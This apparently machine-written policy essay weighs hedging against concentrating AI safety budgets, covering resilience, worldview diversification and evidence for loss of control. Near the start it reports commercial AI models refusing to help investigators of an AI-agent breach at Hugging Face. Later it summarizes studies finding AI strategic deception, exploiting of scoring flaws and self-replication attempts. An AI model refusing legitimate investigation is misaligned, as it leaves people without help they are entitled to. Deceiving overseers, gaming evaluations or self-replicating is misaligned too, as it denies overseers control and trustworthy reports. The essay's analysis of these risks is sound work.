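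The attack's speed and scale were newer. The agents carried out thousands of actions from a changing set of temporary machines. Hugging Face detected the attack partly with AI, then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

When Hugging Face was investigating an attack, the commercial AI models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Hugging Face recommends that other organizations have such a model ready before an incident. Doing so is a sensible low-regret measure for a large company, since the model would help with ordinary breaches too, but a small hospital may not have the equipment or staff to use it.

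When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it had found unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials but no tampering with public models. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. The limited known damage is only weak evidence that its defenses worked, because the agents were taking a test, and an attacker who wanted to destroy data might have done much more harm with the same access.

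### RAND's argument for resilience

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, March 2026) proposes making resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, July 2026) argues that resilience could also help a country compete.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. He expects AI to cause accidents regularly, so he focuses on how much of AI's benefit a country keeps after paying for the damage. A country that develops advanced AI second could overtake the first if it handles accidents better. In his example, the second country's costs are 5 percent lower.

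How much this matters depends on how much damage AI causes. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the second country starts five years late. If AI causes damage of 95 a year in the first country, that country gains 5 a year and the second gains 9.75. The second catches up about 10 years after the first started. If the damage is only 50, it catches up after 105 years. Jackson's illustration leaves out the cost of resilience. With damage of 95, the second country's advantage disappears if resilience costs it 4.75 a year.

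His argument that resilience is a hedge is stronger. Better biosecurity would help against natural diseases even if AI-assisted pathogens never appeared, and many precautions that the United States took after the September 11 attacks proved useful against other dangers. Most resilience measures also work before anyone knows who caused an incident. That would have helped in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where participants couldn't settle on a response without knowing who was responsible.

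One objection is that general resilience has no natural stopping point. A vaccine program can stop when everyone at risk has had a dose, but a hospital can always buy another generator or hold another exercise. In principle, spending should stop when the next measure costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose an outage costs a hospital 1 unit of money a day. Reducing the recovery time from ten days to three costs 2 units, and reducing it further to one day costs another 2. If one outage is certain during the equipment's lifetime, the first improvement saves 7 units and the second saves 2, which just covers its cost. If the chance of an outage is one-half, the expected savings fall to 3.5 and 1, so only the first improvement is worth buying.

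This calculation covers outages from every cause, so the hospital can use its records of power cuts and ordinary ransomware instead of a forecast of AI attacks. But those records provide little information about an attack that closes every hospital in a region at once, when each day without service could cost far more.

Another objection is that resilience is hard to measure. The Estonian doctrine partly answers both objections. Raieste and colleagues would limit the list of functions that must not fail and allow each of them only minutes of disruption. Services such as tax collection and transportation could run in a reduced form for hours or days. Officials can then measure resilience by rehearsing whether a service recovers in time, and they can see when they have done enough to meet the target. They still have to decide whether recovery within minutes is worth the price, and every ministry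 will have a reason to argue that its own services belong on the list.

### Why these measures go unfunded

If these measures pay for themselves, it is unclear why the Five Eyes agencies still have to recommend them. Economists asked a similar question about insulation and efficient appliances. One possible answer is that the measures cost more than their supporters think. Replacing a hospital's old software may mean retraining nurses and closing a department for a week, and the price of the software includes neither. With these costs included, the measure may not be no-regret.

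Often, however, the organization that pays for a defense doesn't receive most of the benefit. Suppose a company that sells billing software to hospitals could spend 3 on better access controls, which would save it 2 and save the hospitals 4. Society would gain 3, but the company would lose 1, so it has no financial reason to act.

Jackson describes a related problem that researchers identified after the September 11 attacks. A firm may not invest in protection if it expects harm to reach it through less careful firms anyway. If a hospital's controls cost 3 and save it 5 when its suppliers are secure but only 2 when they aren't, the hospital should invest only if it expects the suppliers to do the same. The suppliers may reason the same way about the hospital, in which case nobody invests.

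Public budgets have a similar weakness. The department that pays for backups this year may not be the one that avoids a loss in five years, and it can't spend another department's savings.

Raieste and colleagues would address this by requiring minimum controls, checking them through independent audits and favoring secure suppliers in government contracts. Jackson suggests liability, insurance and cooperation between companies. These measures can make organizations pay more of the cost of the risks they create, but they don't give a poor organization the money to comply. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research center, reports disparities in resources. A small water utility may be unable to afford a standard that a large bank can easily meet, so a government that wants both to comply will probably have to pay part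 of the utility's bill.

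## The argument over hedging or concentrating in AI safety planning

After buying the measures that pay for themselves, an agency must decide how to spend the rest of its budget. It can *hedge* by spreading the money so that one wrong forecast won't ruin the plan, or it can *concentrate* most of it on one threat or strategy. It can hedge by buying either a broad defense or several tailored ones. AI safety specialists disagree about whether hedging or concentrating is better, and they rely on argument because nobody has measured how either performs against advanced AI.

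### Why some planners want to hedge

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that the pace of progress toward AGI and the world that would follow it are both uncertain. He described five problems AGI could cause: a sudden decisive weapon, a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI systems that act independently of people, and instability as countries race to get ahead. In this testimony, which draws on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd, he suggested using all five to judge the national defense strategy. A plan fitted to one path, such as a race that the United States wins, might do well on the first problem and badly on the last.

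Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about an all-out race driven by the belief that the first country to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy borrows from the Cold War, when nuclear forces that could ride out a first strike and still retaliate helped stabilize the rivalry by giving each side little reason to strike first. Similarly, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep future leaders' options open. This hedges against uncertainty about who will build AGI first, and when. Because the strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, it won't satisfy people who think the speed of development is the main danger.

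A plan that depends on one path can fail at several points. Under a proposal called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), rival countries would threaten to attack each other's AI projects to deter a race to *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold for an attack.

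The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor hedging for a different reason: people disagree about the risks and have no good way to settle the disagreement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis because there are no similar past events or precise models. They conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They add that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they are right, a government has some reason to avoid restrictive measures even when its own experts are confident in the forecast.

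Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience and describe three groups of measures as "no regret": protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise and trust, and setting up direct defenses such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections. They use the term for measures that help however AI develops, which is a weaker test than the strict one described earlier. Their third group also includes defenses against identified AI risks, so they do not oppose tailored defenses.

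Hedging can also mean being ready to change plans. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) notes that US leaders could see many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the most challenging forms those trends might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be able to adapt their strategy, whatever they currently expect from AI. Despite the title, they do not recommend building everything around one worst case.

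### Why others want to concentrate

One argument for concentrating is that a single threat may account for most of the expected harm. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, plans around the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Its *Summary* (2026) of its governance proposals recommends building an "off switch," the legal and technical means to halt advanced AI development. MIRI wants governments to start now because the infrastructure could take years to build. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) goes further and argues that AGI and superintelligence should not be built at all.

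Jackson thinks that discussion of AI has focused too much on extremes such as extinction and radical abundance. He expects many futures in between, where frequent accidents costing from millions to billions of dollars add up. Both views can be reasonable, depending on how likely a catastrophe is. A hundred accidents costing $1 billion each would do $100 billion of damage, which is also the expected damage from a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage from the catastrophe would be ten times that of the accidents if its chance were 1 in 100, and a tenth if its chance were 1 in 10,000.

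Other planners concentrate on one strategy because they think it would help with several problems. AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's successor to its detailed 2025 scenario AI 2027, recommends delaying superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that co-author Thomas Larsen wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, says a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence raises. MIRI likewise says that the ability to monitor and restrict AI development would reduce the risk of terrorism.

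These plans therefore address a broad range of problems but depend on specific conditions to work. Delay helps only if governments can enforce it and people use the time to build defenses. If researchers found a way to build superintelligence on ordinary computers, controls on large data centers would no longer be enough. Political support is also uncertain. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A.

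The same group, AI Futures Project, defends planning in detail from one scenario. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they improve the world. This is a good test, because a vague plan can hide that nobody has the authority or time to carry it out, but passing it shows only that the plan could work in that story.

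The UK's Government Office for Science takes the opposite approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates the 2023 scenarios, combines six major uncertainties in different ways so that officials can test policies against contrasting outcomes. An agency could use both methods by describing in detail how its plan would unfold in each of several futures. It would then be less likely to repeat the transportation experts' mistake of favoring whatever suits the last scenario discussed.

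### Diminishing returns and thresholds

The case for spreading money across defenses depends partly on how each defense's benefits grow with spending. Suppose an agency has a budget of 4 and faces either threat A, with probability 0.7, or threat B, with probability 0.3. A defense that receives *x* prevents a loss of 30√*x* if its threat occurs, so each extra dollar prevents less loss than the one before.

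Putting everything into A prevents an expected loss of 42, and an even split prevents 42.4. The best division, about 3.4 for A and 0.6 for B, prevents 45.7. Diminishing returns therefore favor an unequal split. The benefit of splitting shrinks as one threat becomes more important. If A had a probability of 0.95, the best division would prevent less than 0.1 more than putting everything into A.

Now suppose each defense costs 3, does nothing until it is complete, and then prevents a loss of 60 if its threat comes. Splitting the budget of 4 evenly would prevent nothing, while completing the defense against A would prevent an expected loss of 42. Thresholds like this favor concentrating only if the budget is too small to finish both defenses. With a budget of 6, the agency could buy both and prevent a loss of 60 whichever threat came.

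The off switch probably has to cover some minimum share of the world's large data centers to be useful, because halting only half of them might move the work to the other half. Hospital backups have no such minimum, since each hospital benefits from its own.

But it may be impossible to reach a threshold, however much is spent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organizations is infeasible, because the knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling. Suppose that in the example, a broad package costing 4 would prevent a loss of 25 whichever threat came. Concentrating on A would then be better only if the chance of completing that defense exceeded about 60 percent. So people who think an off switch is essential and people who think it is impossible may agree about the threshold but disagree about the chance of reaching it.

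Two incomplete measures sometimes also depend on each other. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs both a world in which people keep meaningful control over their lives alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to build that world. If they are right, funding both is not a hedge, because neither investment would be much use if the other failed.

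Preparing to concentrate later is a possible compromise. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that governments decide in advance at what point the automation of AI research would become too dangerous. Companies would then have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. According to the post, this will be impossible without preparation now. Preparing would in effect give governments a real option to slow AI research.

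### One group and the whole field

A research group can concentrate on one threat while the field as a whole hedges. Suppose there are two threats, and the defense against each costs 3 and does nothing until complete. Ten groups each have a budget of 4. If every group works alone and splits its money evenly between the threats, none finishes a defense. If five groups work on each threat instead, society gets defenses against both.

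Specialists may also produce more because they build up knowledge that a group working on five subjects would not. The COVID-19 vaccines involved both specialization and hedging, since coronavirus specialists did much of the early research and the US government backed several vaccine platforms.

What a group should specialize in depends on what others already fund. In the earlier example of defenses with diminishing returns, suppose the field spends 36 on threat A and 4 on threat B. Even if A has a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.4, the next dollar prevents twice as much expected loss if spent on B. A group that considers A the greater threat should therefore still work on B, unless its skills are useful only against A.

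This supports one common argument for concentrating on extreme AI risks, that broad defenses will attract money anyway because they help with familiar problems. The premise is doubtful, however. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on risks such as pandemics, and the projected US funding shortfall for medical countermeasures supports that complaint. A donor would have to check how much others spend on a particular measure, and whether those others would spend less if the donor paid for more of it.

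A field of specialists has to diversify deliberately. If every group reads the same forecast and picks the most likely threat, they will all build defenses against that threat and none against the others. Even groups that work on different threats may share an assumption, such as how quickly AI will improve, and their defenses could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

A national government, like the field as a whole, has more reason to hedge than a research group does, because it can't assume that someone else will protect its citizens from the threats it ignores. It can hedge by funding specialized teams, without asking each team to prepare for every threat.

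### Worldview diversification

Some donors hedge across belief systems as well as threats. Holden Karnofsky proposed *worldview diversification* in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favors a certain kind of giving. The funder puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible and tries to spend each share as well as possible by that worldview's standards.

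Diversifying across worldviews differs from maximizing expected value. Suppose a funder gives a 10 percent chance to a worldview under which a dollar spent on preventing extinction does 1,000 units of good. It gives a 90 percent chance to another under which a dollar spent on public health does 10 units and a dollar spent on preventing extinction does nothing. The expected values are 100 for preventing extinction and 9 for public health. A funder that maximizes expected value therefore spends everything on preventing extinction, even though it thinks the worldview that favors doing so is probably wrong, while a diversifying funder supports both causes. Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying included diminishing returns and the value of building knowledge in several fields in case the funder changes its mind.

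Critics often object that the shares are arbitrary. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate worldview, and splitting one into two could increase its share, much as splitting the pathogen future changed the earlier count of successes. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected in 2023 that fixed annual amounts for each cause also lead to inconsistent trade-offs. Suppose two worldviews each receive $10 a year. The first has projects that produce 3 units of value per dollar this year and 1 next year, while the second has projects that produce 1 this year and 3 next year. If each year's money is spent on the worldview that receives it, each gets 40 units over the two years. If the second lends its money to the first this year and is repaid next year, each gets 60.

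A more serious problem for AI policy is that a measure can help under one worldview and do harm under another, so Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work. Restricting access to powerful models might contain a superintelligence, but it could also leave everyone dependent on a few companies. Releasing models openly could reduce that dependence but make a superintelligence harder to contain. The table uses invented numbers to show how much harm each policy prevents, and a negative number means the policy adds harm.

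| Policy | AI remains controllable | AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict models | −20 | 40 |
| Release models openly | 30 | −30 |
| Half the effort on each | 5 | 5 |
| Require transparency | 10 | 10 |

Whether or not AI becomes hard to control, requiring transparency is better than dividing effort between open release and restrictions. Transparency is the best choice if the probability that AI becomes hard to control is between one-third and one-half. Someone who puts that probability at 0.1 would prefer open release, and someone who puts it at 0.9 would prefer restrictions, but both would expect transparency to do some good. A useful hedge is therefore a measure that works under both worldviews rather than two measures that undo each other.

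Narayanan and Kapoor do not always follow this principle themselves. They recommend cautiously promoting open models, while acknowledging that this could make a superintelligence harder to control and that policymakers should be ready to change course. The policy is only partly reversible, because a government can stop future releases but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. For the models already released, the policy depends on their worldview being right.

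### Loss of control as a basis for planning

The hardest case for both sides is loss of control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. MIRI and Aguirre build their plans around such dangers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception and the ability to self-replicate. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the intended property and covered it fully, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the laboratory.

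Uuk and colleagues conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible." They found some evidence of strategic deception, and of systems exploiting flaws in how developers score them. The two studies of self-replication had opposite results. The evidence tended to suggest that systems lack *situational awareness*, which roughly means a system's knowledge of what it is and its situation. No study was strong enough to firmly establish that any of the eight properties was present.

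This rating describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the probability is low, so an agency can't use it in an expected-loss calculation. The review covers systems only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Uuk and colleagues also warn that researchers may be unable to get realistic evidence about the most dangerous properties without taking unacceptable risks. If so, an agency that waits for strong evidence might not get it until a disaster happens.

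They advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to take resources from risks with better evidence. That is sensible for a regulator that must cover many risks, but it doesn't refute a planner who thinks the potential harm is large enough to outweigh the weak evidence. Three of the six authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, so people close to each other in the field can rate the evidence as weak and still take the threat very seriously.

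It is also disputed whether broad societal defenses would help, and the answer depends on how far control has been lost. Uuk and colleagues cite a classification that separates a *bounded* loss of control, which is severe but fairly easy to stop, from a *strict* one, which is severe and very hard to stop. The usual broad measures should help against a bounded loss, since backups restore a hospital's records whether a criminal or an AI system destroyed them. They might only delay the harm from a strict loss. Uuk and colleagues consider monitoring after release necessary but insufficient for the worst cases, because people might be unable to detect the incident or recover from it.

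Suppose a strict loss of control has probability *q* and would do 10,000 units of damage. A tailored safety program would prevent a tenth of that damage on average, while a broad package at the same price would prevent 10 units of expected damage from other threats. The tailored program is better if *q* is above 1 percent. If the broad package would also prevent 2 percent of the damage from a strict loss of control, the threshold rises to 1.25 percent. But if the tailored program would prevent only 1 percent of that damage, compared with the broad package's 2 percent, the broad package is better whatever *q* is. People who argue only about the probability may overlook a larger disagreement about whether the tailored program would work.

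A hedged plan can also cover loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting at which members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no regrets" actions against misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities and potential loss of control. One possible action is testing for self-replication or persuasion, since Uuk and colleagues note that both abilities could also help people misuse AI.

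### What would settle a particular choice

Suppose an agency has to choose between paying for the monitoring that an off switch would need and paying for hospital backups. Supporters of the two options could settle the choice without sharing a worldview if they agreed on these facts:

- how much harm each option would prevent with the money available, and whether the monitoring would be any use before it covered nearly all large data centers
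- how much other governments and donors already spend on each option, and whether they would spend less if the agency spent more
- whether backups would help against an AI system that had escaped control, and whether the monitoring would help against ordinary criminals
- whether either option would make another threat worse, and whether the agency could reverse it
- whether each option would be ready before the threat arrived, a question that also divided participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, whose advice depended on how much time they thought they had
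- whether the probability of losing control is above or below the level at which the better choice changes, even if they can't agree on the probability itself
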